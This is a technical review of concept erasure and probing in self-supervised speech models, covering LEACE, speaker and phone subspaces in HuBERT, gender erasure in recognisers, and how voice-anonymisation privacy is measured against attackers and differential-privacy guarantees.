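Anna's average is (1, 0) and Ben's is (−1, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number. But that number is 3 and −1 for Anna and 1 and −3 for Ben, so no threshold on it identifies the speaker in more than three of the four cases. Its sign always gives the correct phone, so this "speaker subspace" identifies phones better than speakers.

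Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the phone and identifies the speaker every time. A good probe would find this direction, but it is the wrong one to remove. Projecting it out leaves (2.5, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) for Anna and (1.5, 1.5) and (−2.5, −2.5) for Ben, and a new probe can still identify the speaker in three of the four cases.

LEACE uses both directions. It measures how much speaker information a vector holds along the reading direction, then subtracts that amount along the difference between the averages. For Anna's "a", the reading is 1, so LEACE subtracts (1, 0) and leaves (2, 2). This removes the difference between the two speakers and leaves the phone contribution unchanged.

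For real vectors, the formula is r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ), where μ is the average of all the vectors. It works in three steps:

1. Subtract μ and multiply by the whitening matrix W. Whitening stretches and squeezes the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction and their numbers are uncorrelated. In the toy example, this stops the large phone differences from drowning out the speaker.
2. Use the projection P to keep only the part that lies in the directions along which the whitened class averages differ. With k classes there are at most k − 1 such directions, which is why 18 parts of speech cost BERT 17.
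3. Undo the whitening with W⁺, the inverse of W (or its nearest equivalent if W has no inverse), and subtract the result from the original vector.

The outcome is usually an oblique projection, meaning that the part it removes isn't perpendicular to the part it leaves. Belrose and colleagues prove that among all linear maps with a constant shift that make the class averages equal, LEACE changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance. In the toy example, the mean squared change is 1 for LEACE and 5 for setting the first number to 0. Earlier researchers had assumed that erasure should use perpendicular projections, because these move a point to the nearest place in a given subspace. Belrose and colleagues point out that erasure determines which directions must disappear but leaves open which subspace the vectors end up in.

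The difference wouldn't affect a newly trained linear probe, since (2, 2) and (0, 2) carry the same information, but it would affect the next layer of a finished network, whose weights were trained on the original vectors. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model, and measured how badly it then predicted text. Its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a similar method that ignores correlations between the numbers. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. A researcher who tried only the cruder method would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

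### What equal averages guarantee

LEACE guarantees that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on the data used to fit LEACE. A linear probe gives a vector x the score w·x + b, so its average score for Anna's frames is w·(Anna's average vector) + b. If every speaker has the same average vector, every speaker also gets the same average score.

The losses used to train probes, such as cross-entropy, are convex. For a convex loss, the average loss over a set of scores is never lower than the loss at their average. So giving every frame the shared average score never raises the loss, and a probe that does this ignores its input. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the averages differ, some linear predictor does better than a constant guess.

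The theorem covers loss, but a probe can still beat chance on accuracy. Suppose Anna's readings along some direction are 1, 1 and −2, and Ben's are −1, −1 and 2. Both average 0, but guessing the speaker from the sign is right two times in three. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a measure of ranking in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They add that a probe trained to the lowest possible loss on the data used to fit LEACE will give every example the same score, so testing LEACE on that data can't show how well it works on other data.

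New recordings, even of the same speakers, shift the averages slightly, so they are no longer exactly equal. New speakers are a bigger problem, because the differences between 40 speakers' averages span at most 39 directions, and a 41st speaker may differ from them in a direction that LEACE did not remove.

Equal averages can also hide differences within groups, which LEACE does not remove. For example, the fourth number added to Anna's and Ben's vectors earlier identifies the speaker only once the phone is known. He and colleagues applied LEACE to pictures of faces in four image models. In all four, linear probes could still detect the erased attribute among pictures that shared a second attribute. They also proved that when two attributes are associated, no eraser can equalise the averages both overall and within groups while keeping any linear signal for the second attribute. Speaker and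 phone are close to independent, so that conflict matters less here, but differences within groups can remain after erasure even when the attributes are not associated.

### HuBERT with new speakers

Naowarat and colleagues tested all five methods on layer 11 of HuBERT, which earlier work had found best for phonetic tasks. They estimated the subspaces from five hours of LibriSpeech recordings by 40 readers. For 40 other LibriSpeech readers, they trained the probes on 70% of each reader's frames (240 minutes in total) and tested them on the remaining 30% (100 minutes).

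The subspace is therefore fitted without the test speakers, but the probe is trained on recordings of them. This fairly represents the problem of erasing identity in advance when an attacker already has recordings of the target. Earlier erasure studies often fitted the subspace and the probe on the same data, where LEACE's guarantee holds automatically.

The scores for the speaker subspace, in percent, were:

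| Method | Retention | Leakage score | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |
| LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| LDA | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| Covariance | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| Centroid PCA | 18.1 | 54.3 | 38.7 | 12.5 |
| Random directions | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 | 12.4 |

With LEACE, a linear probe identifies the speaker correctly 48.9% of the time inside the "speaker subspace" and 54.4% of the time outside it. By this measure, more speaker information lies outside the subspace than inside, and the leakage score is 20 times the chance level. No other method contains the speaker information better.

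In the table, LEACE matches LDA on retention and purity, and the covariance method on leakage score and interference. This follows from the formula, because LEACE reads along the LDA directions and removes the covariance directions. Whitening improves what a probe finds inside the subspace but doesn't change what a new linear probe can find outside it.

The 2023 method, centroid PCA, has the lowest purity in the table, slightly below random directions. Inside its speaker subspace, the phone error rate is 38.7%, so a probe identifies the phone correctly 61.3% of the time, compared with 18.1% for the speaker. This low purity is compatible with the finding that speaker and phone averages are nearly orthogonal, because orthogonality measures give more weight to large differences, whereas a probe can amplify a small difference between phones if it is consistent. With 40 directions available, several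 small overlaps are enough for a probe to identify the phone.

The random row also provides a control that Liu and colleagues' removal test lacked. Phone error is 12.4% after removing 40 random directions from HuBERT and 12.5% after removing the centroid PCA directions. Low interference is therefore weak evidence that speaker and phone are separate, because removing almost any 40 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions barely affects phone recognition. The purity of LEACE's subspace is better evidence. That subspace is far better than a random one for recognising speakers and far worse for recognising phones. A phone probe using only this subspace is right 11.7% of the time, compared with 7.8% for always guessing the most frequent phone.

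The same experiment with phone subspaces gave these results. Purity and interference are now speaker error rates.

| Method | Retention | Leakage score | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |
| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| LDA | 82.5 | 86.0 | 94.6 | 22.0 |
| Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| Covariance | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.8 | 21.1 |
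| Centroid PCA | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.6 | 21.1 |
| Random directions | 57.9 | 87.6 | 92.5 | 22.5 |

Logistic regression behaves here as the first toy network did. A probe recognises phones with 87.0% accuracy from the logistic regression subspace alone, compared with 87.8% from the whole vector. But after that subspace is removed, a new probe still reaches 85.6%. The subspace defined by a phone probe's weights is therefore not the only place where HuBERT stores phone information, despite near-perfect retention.

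Naowarat and colleagues conclude that phone information is contained, and that description fits phone information much better than speaker information. Removing the LEACE subspace takes away 73% of the phone probe's advantage over guessing the most frequent phone, compared with 33% of the speaker probe's advantage over chance. But the leakage score of 29.6% is nearly four times the ideal, so "mostly contained" would be more accurate. New classes can't explain this leak, because the same 39 phones appear in all three data sets. The guarantee failed when only the recordings and speakers changed.

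A probe restricted to 40 random directions in HuBERT recognises phones 57.9% of the time but speakers only 7.5%. Phone differences in this layer are large enough to show up almost anywhere, which also makes them hard to damage.

### More speakers and more dimensions

The poor speaker scores could mean that 40 dimensions can't hold the information, or that the 40 found with LEACE were the wrong ones. Naowarat and colleagues tested this by estimating the subspace from the same recordings they used to train the probe. Containment and disentanglement became nearly ideal, and the leakage score fell to chance. So 40 dimensions are enough for 40 known speakers, but another group of 40 speakers needs different dimensions.

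They then estimated the subspace from 1,172 speakers, about 29 times as many as before, and varied its size. The test speakers were again not among those used to estimate the subspace.

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage score | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
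| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| Ideal | 80.0 | 2.7 | 92.1 | 12.2 |

At 40 dimensions, the extra speakers reduce the leakage score from 54.4% to 39.7%, which is still about 15 times chance. Adding dimensions reduces it much more, to 6.9% with 500, but the "speaker subspace" then takes up nearly two thirds of the whole space. Its purity also drops from 89.0% to 30.2%, so a probe can identify the phone from inside the subspace about 70% of the time.

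After the 500 dimensions are removed, a probe on the remaining 268 still recognises the phone 83% of the time, compared with 88% for the whole vector. Phone information can thus be read both inside and outside the removed subspace, as Anna's identity could in the first toy network. The 268 dimensions are useful to someone who only wants to hide the speaker, since they keep most of the phone information and little of the voice, but the two are not cleanly divided. Removing more of the speaker information soon makes phones much harder to recognise, and the phone error rises to 36.6% when 700 dimensions are removed. Naowarat and colleagues report no random baseline for these larger subspaces, so part of the fall in the leakage score may come from having fewer dimensions left to probe.

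Choosing a different layer doesn't yield a subspace that holds all the speaker information either. Naowarat and colleagues repeated the analysis in every layer, using LEACE with 40 training speakers. Speaker retention and leakage scores were both higher in early layers and lower in middle layers. This suggests that layers differ in how much speaker information a linear probe can find rather than in how well a subspace contains it. Phone subspaces had near-ideal retention in every layer, and their leakage changed little.

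Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with any concept that has an open-ended set of classes, such as faces or the world's languages. Researchers can estimate a phone subspace from examples of every English phone, but they have to estimate a speaker subspace from a sample of voices because they can't collect them all.

### Erasing gender from speech recognisers

Speech corpora label gender with two classes, and every new speaker belongs to one of them, so gender should be easier to erase for new speakers than identity. An earlier experiment in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow, 2024) supports this. It applied LEACE to large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT that had been fine-tuned to transcribe English.

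Krishnan and colleagues used concept scrubbing, a procedure from the LEACE paper. It erases the concept from the first layer's vectors, passes the result to the next layer, fits a new eraser there, and continues through the last layer. The erasers must be fitted one layer at a time because each erasure changes what later layers receive. No speaker appears in both the training and test sets, which for LibriSpeech contain 251 and 40 readers. They also trained new probes after each erasure, so the experiment passes both checks that matter here.

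The new linear probes did little better than chance on the vectors entering each layer, but in the early layers, a linear probe on the same layer's output recovered gender almost completely. A small nonlinear probe could also recover it from the erased input. Gender had survived in a form that equalizing the averages doesn't remove, and the layer turned some of it back into a form that a linear probe could detect. The linear probe on the output failed to recover gender only in the last two layers.

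Krishnan and colleagues describe the loss of transcription accuracy as small, which is true for wav2vec 2.0. Its word error rate rose from 2.76% to 2.77% on LibriSpeech and from 23.96% to 24.18% on TIMIT. HuBERT's rose more, from 2.07% to 2.90% on LibriSpeech, which is 40% more errors, and from 19.23% to 21.57% on TIMIT. They did not remove random directions for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the increase comes from losing gender in particular.

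Krishnan and colleagues also trained probes on ten evenly spaced frames to find where in the recording the models encode gender. In the last four layers of the transcription models, probes on the first and last frames still detected gender, while those on the frames in between were close to chance. A probe trained on either end frame also worked on the other. The ends of a recording often contain silence, so the models must be moving the information there from elsewhere. They suggest that training for transcription clears gender out of the middle frames to make room for the words, which would explain why erasure works so well in these layers.

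### Subtracting a prediction of the voice

In *Eta-WavLM*, Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025) assumed that each WavLM vector s is the sum of a part that depends on the speaker and a remainder η: s = Aᵀd + b + η, where d summarises the speaker's voice, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. This let them avoid choosing a fixed subspace. To get d, they ran the recording through ECAPA-TDNN, a network built to recognise speakers, and used PCA to reduce its 192-number output to 128 numbers.

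They found A and b by least squares, using 100 random frames from each utterance in LibriSpeech's full training set of nearly 1,000 hours. To process a new recording, the method computes d from that recording, predicts the speaker's contribution, and subtracts it from every frame. The new speaker doesn't need to resemble any training speaker's average, because d describes the voice in the new recording.

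They tested it on ten speakers from the LibriSpeech test set whose speech had not been used to fit A and b. They trained a new classifier (a support vector machine) on the processed vectors, so this experiment also passes both checks. Speaker accuracy fell from 82.3% to 55.7%, which is still more than five times the roughly 10% expected from guessing. The paper's abstract describes the result as speaker independence. Its limitations section acknowledges that traces of identity remain, but "traces" understates how much speaker information is left.

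Ruggiero and colleagues think the quality of the speaker summary may explain the remainder. The choice of summary clearly matters, since accuracy was still 74.0% after the subtraction with the alternative speaker network Resemblyzer and no PCA. But even a perfect summary might not be enough, because the method subtracts the same vector from every frame of an utterance and so can't remove differences between voices that depend on the phone. Kamper and colleagues' voice conversion experiments showed that such differences matter.

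Removing only part of the speaker information still helped with voice conversion. Ruggiero and colleagues converted 60 test utterances from 20 speakers into each of two target voices. Using the processed WavLM vectors instead of the unprocessed ones reduced the word error rate from 4.56% to 3.81% for one target and from 5.14% to 4.64% for the other. Automatically measured similarity to the source speaker fell from 52.8% to 47.6% and from 54.3% to 48.3%, while similarity to the target rose. With so few utterances, the differences in word error rate amount to a handful of words, but there is no sign that the subtraction damaged the content.

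## How measured leakage depends on the test

After Naowarat and colleagues removed the best speaker subspace they could find in HuBERT, a new linear probe still recognised the speaker 54.4% of the time. This result is specific to that kind of probe, trained on 240 minutes of speech. A stronger probe might recognise the speaker more often from the same vectors, and a network that transcribes the words might not use the speaker information the probe finds.

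### Present, readable and used

Someone who says that a vector contains speaker information may mean any of the following:

- Present: knowing the vector changes the odds of who is speaking, whether or not anyone has a method for working it out.
- Readable: a given kind of probe, with a given amount of training data, recognises speakers in new recordings better than chance.
- Used: the network's output depends on the information.

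Information must be present for a probe to read it or a network to use it. But a probe may be unable to read information that is present, and the network may not use information that a probe can read.

A probe's accuracy sets a minimum for how much speaker information a vector contains. For K equally common speakers and a probe with error rate e, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of log₂K − H(e) − e·log₂(K − 1) bits, where H(e) = −e·log₂e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e). Identifying one of 40 speakers takes log₂40, or 5.3 bits, and an accuracy of 54.4% implies that the vector contains at least 1.9 of those bits. An accuracy of 2.5%, which is chance, implies a minimum of 0 bits. The true amount could be anything from 0 to 5.3 bits, so a failed probe is weak evidence that speaker information is absent.

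In the toy network with Anna and Ben, the fourth number identified the speaker only when the phone was known. A linear probe trained on this number and the one encoding the phone gives every frame the same score. A probe that can reverse the sign of the fourth number whenever the phone is "a" identifies the speaker every time. Similarly, after Krishnan and colleagues erased gender from speech recognisers, a small nonlinear probe could still recover it but a linear one could not.

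Using the strongest possible probe creates the opposite problem. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, summarizing earlier work, that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property that can be computed from the network's input. For example, a speaker recognition network identifies people from the raw sound wave, even though the wave doesn't store the speaker's identity in any convenient form. The results from such a probe would reflect what the probe can compute and reveal little about the layer it reads.

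Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to learn the task. Their control task gives each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In one comparison, a layer of the language model ELMo and a random representation gave similar accuracy for parts of speech, but ELMo's selectivity was much higher. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that linear probes tend to be selective and nonlinear ones tend not to be.

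A speech version of the control could assign each speaker a random "gender". If the same speakers appear in the training and test recordings, a probe can predict even these random labels well by learning which label goes with each voice. High accuracy for gender is therefore convincing only when the test speakers are absent from the training recordings.

Measured leakage also depends on the amount of labelled speech. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) studies networks built to recognise everyday sounds. It measures the statistical dependence between their vectors and those of a speaker recognition network and, separately, the accuracy of a linear probe as the attacker gets more recordings of each person. The test has only five speakers with five test clips each, so each clip changes the accuracy by four percentage points.

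### Eleven models, layer by layer

Chiu and colleagues applied a probe of medium strength to every layer of 11 speech models. The probe was a network with one hidden layer of 500 units. Their data set combines audiobooks, the VCTK corpus and acted emotional speech from 1,327 speakers. They trained the probes on 212,400 utterances, picked each model's best layer using another 23,603, and tested on 200. Layer 0 in the table is the output of the convolutional encoder, before the Transformer.

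| Model | Transformer layers | Best layer for speaker | Accuracy on 23,603 utterances | Accuracy on 200 test utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 12 | 3 | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| HuBERT Base | 12 | 0 | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | 12 | 0 | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base-Plus | 12 | 0 | 77.9% | 76.0% |
| WavLM Base | 12 | 0 | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| WavLM Base-Plus | 12 | 0 | 83.6% | 83.5% |
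| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 24 | 19 | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| HuBERT Large | 24 | 3 | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Large | 24 | 4 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| WavLM Large | 24 | 3 | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| HuBERT XLarge | 48 | 6 | 95.6% | 95.0% |

The probe identifies the speaker with 75.0% to 99.5% accuracy on the test set. WavLM Large does about as well as five networks built to recognise speakers, which score 98.0% to 99.0% on the same utterances. Chiu and colleagues link its strong result to training on noisy and multi-speaker audio, but among the smaller models, wav2vec 2.0 Base scores higher than both WavLM models. For five of the six smaller models, the probe does best on a layer before the Transformer.

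In several of the large models, speaker accuracy falls in the middle layers and rises again in later ones. This conflicts with the common view that the last layers keep mainly linguistic content. The strength of the evidence varies, however. The layer-by-layer curves come from the 200 test utterances, so at 75% accuracy the margin of error is about 6 points either way. The result for wav2vec 2.0 Large is firmer, because its best layer is also 19 of 24 on the larger set of 23,603 utterances.

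Chiu and colleagues also note that they split the training and validation data by utterance, so the same reader's recordings can appear in both sets, and the probe may partly be detecting the microphone or the room. They add that a different probe could give different results.

Studies of the base version of wav2vec 2.0 disagree about which layers allow the speaker to be identified most accurately. *INSIDESSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) trained linear probes on 100 hours of LibriSpeech and found that speaker accuracy falls in the deeper layers. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) also used linear probes and the same 100 hours, but found that accuracy rises towards the later layers. The two studies differ in details such as how they sampled frames and fitted the probes. Chiu and colleagues used a stronger probe and averaged frames, and found that accuracy peaked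 at layer 3.

Even a reliable accuracy doesn't show how much of the vector the speaker accounts for. Shen and colleagues' probes reached 94.5% for speakers and 70.3% for phones, each in its best layer of wav2vec 2.0, but these numbers aren't on a common scale. So they also reverse the probe. They predict each frame's vector from known features, including the speaker, the phone and the sound's acoustic properties, and measure the share of variance left unexplained. Then they drop one group of features and fit the prediction again.

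Suppose the full list of features leaves 60% unexplained, dropping the speaker raises this to 62%, and dropping the phone raises it to 70%. The phone then adds five times as much as the speaker to what the other features explain, even if the speaker is easier to read. In the models they tested, Shen and colleagues found that the speaker's contribution varied strongly with the training task and the data.

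Some methods remove speaker directions according to how much variance each explains, but variance doesn't measure information, as *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) points out.

### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

A layer can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change it and watch the output. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out a test in four steps:

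1. Check that a probe can read the information.
2. Remove it and see whether the network does its main task worse.
3. Check that the loss is greater than after removing the same amount of random information.
4. Put the information back and see whether performance recovers.

Krishnan and colleagues' gender experiment took the first two steps but not the third.

The question matters in practice because speech recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. HuBERT Large gets 12.0% of words wrong when native Spanish speakers read an English passage, and 3.3% when native English speakers read it. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to narrow such gaps in Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 recognisers. They moved the vectors of the group with more errors towards those of the other group by adding a fixed multiple of the direction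 between the two groups to every frame in one layer.

Probes could easily detect the speaker's sex in all three recognisers, and the shift often made them misclassify it. In wav2vec 2.0, the shift raised the share of male speakers whom a probe on the next layer labelled female from 8.1% to 99.9%. The effect had nearly vanished by the last layer, where the share was 39.7% without the shift and 40.6% with it. The word error rate rose slightly, from 36.8% to 36.9%. In Whisper, the effect of a similar shift persisted to the last layer, where the share rose from 5.1% to 96.5%, but the word error rate fell by only 0.24 percentage points.

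Bourrel and colleagues reran 22 settings, most of them chosen because they had looked promising in an earlier search. The largest improvement was 0.68 points, for HuBERT and the Spanish speakers, on 36 recordings. The gap between the two groups was 8.7 points.

So a probe's output can change almost completely while the transcription hardly changes. The recognisers may still use the speaker's sex, because the shift moves the vectors along one direction in one layer, and a network may use another copy of the information, as with the toy network that stored the speaker twice. The error gaps may also have causes other than these attributes, since the groups may differ in recording quality or speaking rate.

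The layers where a probe recovers a feature most accurately may not be the layers where that feature affects the model's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model trained to count shapes. They copied the vector at one shape's position from an image with two shapes into the same position in an image with one. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, although a probe could barely recover the count from such vectors. In the last layers, a probe recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the vector had no effect.

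*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the features that a truth probe reads in a language model with those that most affect whether the model answers "True" or "False". The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common. Removing features from both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

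### A share of attribution

Li, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Model Based on Interpretability*, propose what they call a direct measure of the speaker information left in content vectors. They average a speech model's vectors over an utterance and join the result to a 192-number speaker embedding, a vector from a network trained to recognise speakers. They train a classifier to name the speaker from the combined vector until it is right on all its training data. Then they measure how much each input number contributes to the classifier's answer.

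The contributions are Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing credit among players. For input j out of p, the value is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|!(p − |S| − 1)!/p!] × [f(S with j) − f(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other inputs and f is the classifier's output when it receives only the inputs in the set. In other words, φⱼ is the average change in the output when j joins the inputs already there. Computing this exactly for a thousand inputs is impossible in practice, so Li, Zhu and Li use an approximation called Gradient SHAP.

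Versions of the paper define the residual in two ways. One divides the average absolute value of φ across the content numbers by the average across the speaker numbers, and the other takes the content numbers' share of the total. The results differ greatly because there are four or five times as many content numbers as speaker numbers.

| Model and layer | Ratio of averages | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
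| HuBERT Large, layer 21 | 19% | 50% |
| HuBERT Base, layer 9 | 14% | 35% |
| HuBERT Large, layer 18 | 11% | 36% |
| WavLM Base-Plus, layer 12 | 9% | 27% |
| Whisper encoder | 7% | 28% |
| ContentVec, layer 12 | 5% | 17% |

The headline figures are ratios, about 19% for layer 21 of HuBERT Large and 5% for ContentVec, a model whose training discourages it from encoding the speaker. Switching to shares changes the scale and can also change how models rank. WavLM's residual is higher than Whisper's when measured as a ratio but slightly lower when measured as a share.

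Neither definition measures an amount of information. Suppose a content number c and a speaker number s are both +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben. A classifier that computes a·c + (1 − a)·s gives +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben whatever the value of a. If both numbers average 0, their contributions are a·c and (1 − a)·s, so the content share is 5% if a is 0.05 and 50% if a is 0.5, although c alone identifies the speaker perfectly in both cases. Because s is already a very good source of speaker information, using c adds little to the classifier's accuracy.

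The size of the input values also affects the result. Training that starts with both weights at 0 increases each weight in proportion to the size of its input. Halving c would then reduce its share from 50% to 20% without removing any information. ContentVec shows the same problem in practice. Its residual is only 5%, but Li, Zhu and Li themselves cite a speaker identification accuracy of 37.7% for it, compared with 73.7% for HuBERT.

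They then use the Shapley values as a filter. They standardise the values for the content numbers, scale them and add them to the content vectors as "noise". At full strength, the residual for layer 21 of HuBERT Large falls to 0%, and a speech recogniser's loss rises by 5.1%. At 60% strength, the residual is 2.2% and the loss rises by 0.9%.

Li, Zhu and Li don't describe training a new classifier on the filtered vectors. If they reused the old one, the 0% shows only that a classifier trained on different vectors stopped relying on the filtered ones. An attacker would train a new classifier, as Naowarat and colleagues did after each removal. The added pattern might even help the attacker, because it comes from an explanation of how the classifier recognised that particular speaker. One version of the paper also gives the final residual as −0.05%, which is impossible for a ratio of absolute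 values, so the calculation after filtering must have differed from the stated formula. Testing the claim that the filter removes speaker information requires a new probe trained on the filtered vectors alone.

### Swapping parts between recordings

Some speech systems deliberately split a recording into parts. A natural test is to combine one part of recording A with another part of recording B, turn the combination back into sound and check whether it has the intended properties. Grundhuber and Habets (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction*, show what this test can miss. They studied a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound into a short code and reconstructs it. At each time step, this codec puts 64 numbers into a "speech" part, for the words and the voice, and 64 into an "acoustic" part, for the room. Replacing the acoustic part of a bathroom recording with one from a concert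 hall should make the speaker sound as if they were in the concert hall.

Grundhuber and Habets trained small probes on each part to estimate three properties of the room, including reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. Estimates of reverberation time from the acoustic part had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true values. Estimates from the speech part, which should contain nothing about the room, still had a correlation of more than 0.75.

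Swapping can't detect this leak because the decoder, the network that turns the code back into sound, may ignore the room information in the speech part when it also receives an acoustic part. That information can still be read from the speech part. Good sound quality doesn't show that the parts are separate either, since one version of the codec scored competitively on quality with no detectable separation between them.

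Room information still leaks into the speech part because no training task penalises it. Training does penalise voice information in the acoustic part, because the codec also swaps parts between different speakers. The decoder then has to get the voice from the speech part, and any trace of it in the acoustic part causes errors.

For speaker identity, Grundhuber and Habets report 83.1% accuracy from the speech part and 26.3% from the acoustic part, and describe the speaker as effectively confined to the speech part. But the probe chose among 100 speakers, so 26.3% is many times the accuracy of random guessing. They summarise separation as the gap between the two accuracies, here 56.8 points. Accuracies of 57.8% and 1% would give the same gap with almost no leakage, so the lower accuracy is a better measure of leakage than the gap. They note that 26.3% is a minimum because their probes are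 deliberately simple.

Voice anonymisation has a similar problem, since running a speaker verifier on the finished audio doesn't show where in the system speaker information remained. *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization* (2026) adds a probe for each stream of features inside the system. In one system, extra training reduced the probe's speaker accuracy on the prosody stream from 36.9% to 9.3%. The same kind of probe identified 78.7% of speakers from the pitch of the original recordings alone.

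### Better attackers and a formal guarantee

Privacy in the VoicePrivacy game is the lowest error rate that any attacker can achieve, so a test with one verifier can only overestimate it. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports the size of this overestimate for seven anonymisation systems from the 2024 challenge, which eleven teams attacked. On the same anonymised speech, the best attackers' verifiers reduced the equal error rate (EER) by 7 to 18 percentage points, which is 25% to 44% of the baseline attacker's rate.

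Even so, the EER for the best anonymisers stayed above 25%. At an EER of 25%, a verifier would accept about 750 of the evaluation's 997 same-speaker pairs and 5,160 of its 20,653 different-speaker pairs, so only one accepted pair in eight would be a true match. Tomashenko and colleagues call this moderate protection. The next round of attackers may reduce it further.

A mathematical guarantee would remove the need to keep testing against new attacks if it covered every possible attacker. *DP-VOXLET* (Ngong, D'Iorio and colleagues, 2026) offers one based on differential privacy, a framework that limits what anyone can learn from a randomised output. The method splits an utterance into a speaker vector S and content C. It shortens S to length U if it is longer, adds random noise with standard deviation U/μ to S, and leaves C unchanged. A smaller μ means more noise and more privacy.

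The guarantee limits how well anyone can tell two speakers apart. An attacker who wrongly accepts a share α of different-speaker pairs must wrongly reject at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ) of same-speaker pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting the two error rates equal gives a minimum EER of Φ(−μ/2). For μ = 1, this is 30.9%, though Ngong and colleagues give about 35%.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that nobody can use C to identify the speaker better than chance. A failed probe can't establish this, because another might succeed, and Ngong and colleagues acknowledge that it is "impossible to prove". They add that their results suggest the leakage is minimal in practice, but their measurements don't support this well.

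| μ | Minimum EER under the guarantee | Minimum if two speakers can differ by 2U | Measured EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 34.0% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 37.3% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 30.9% | 36.8% |
| 0.2 | 46.0% | 42.1% | 39.2% |
| 0.1 | 48.0% | 46.0% | 41.2% |

In the last three rows, an ordinary verifier does better than the guarantee allows for any attacker. This may be partly because too little noise was added. Two vectors of length U that point in opposite directions are 2U apart, so the noise should be twice as large to give the stated protection. The third column corrects for this, but the last two measurements are still lower than the guarantee allows.

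Chance may explain some of the remaining difference, because each measurement comes from a single random run. But the measured EER rises only from 34.0% to 41.2% as the noise grows twentyfold. Leakage through C would produce this pattern, because no amount of noise on S can hide what an attacker reads from C. Ngong and colleagues used the 2024 challenge's standard type of verifier, and a stronger one might lower the measured EERs further.

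## What training for separation removes and what it leaves

DP-VOXLET's privacy guarantee holds only if the content vectors reveal nothing about the speaker, and HuBERT and similar models don't produce such vectors. Engineers have therefore tried to train networks that do. They narrow the content vector, round it off, disguise the voice during training, teach the network to transcribe, or penalise it whenever a classifier recognises the speaker.

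Such training can aim at two results. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review, distinguishes invariant features, which respond less to an unwanted factor, from disentangled features, which keep the factors but represent them separately. A content vector with no trace of the voice is invariant because it has discarded the speaker. That is enough to hide someone's identity, but to separate speaker and content, a system must also keep the voice somewhere, in a form that contains no words.

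### Why recordings alone are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can reliably find the independent factors behind a data set from the data alone, without assumptions about the data and the model.

The idea behind the theorem is a rotation. Suppose every recording depends on two independent numbers, z₁ for the voice and z₂ for the speech sound, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives two new numbers, (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which are also independent and follow the same distribution, but each mixes voice and speech sound equally. A generator that rotates the new numbers back and then works like the original produces the same recordings, so someone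 who has only the recordings can't tell which pair is the real one.

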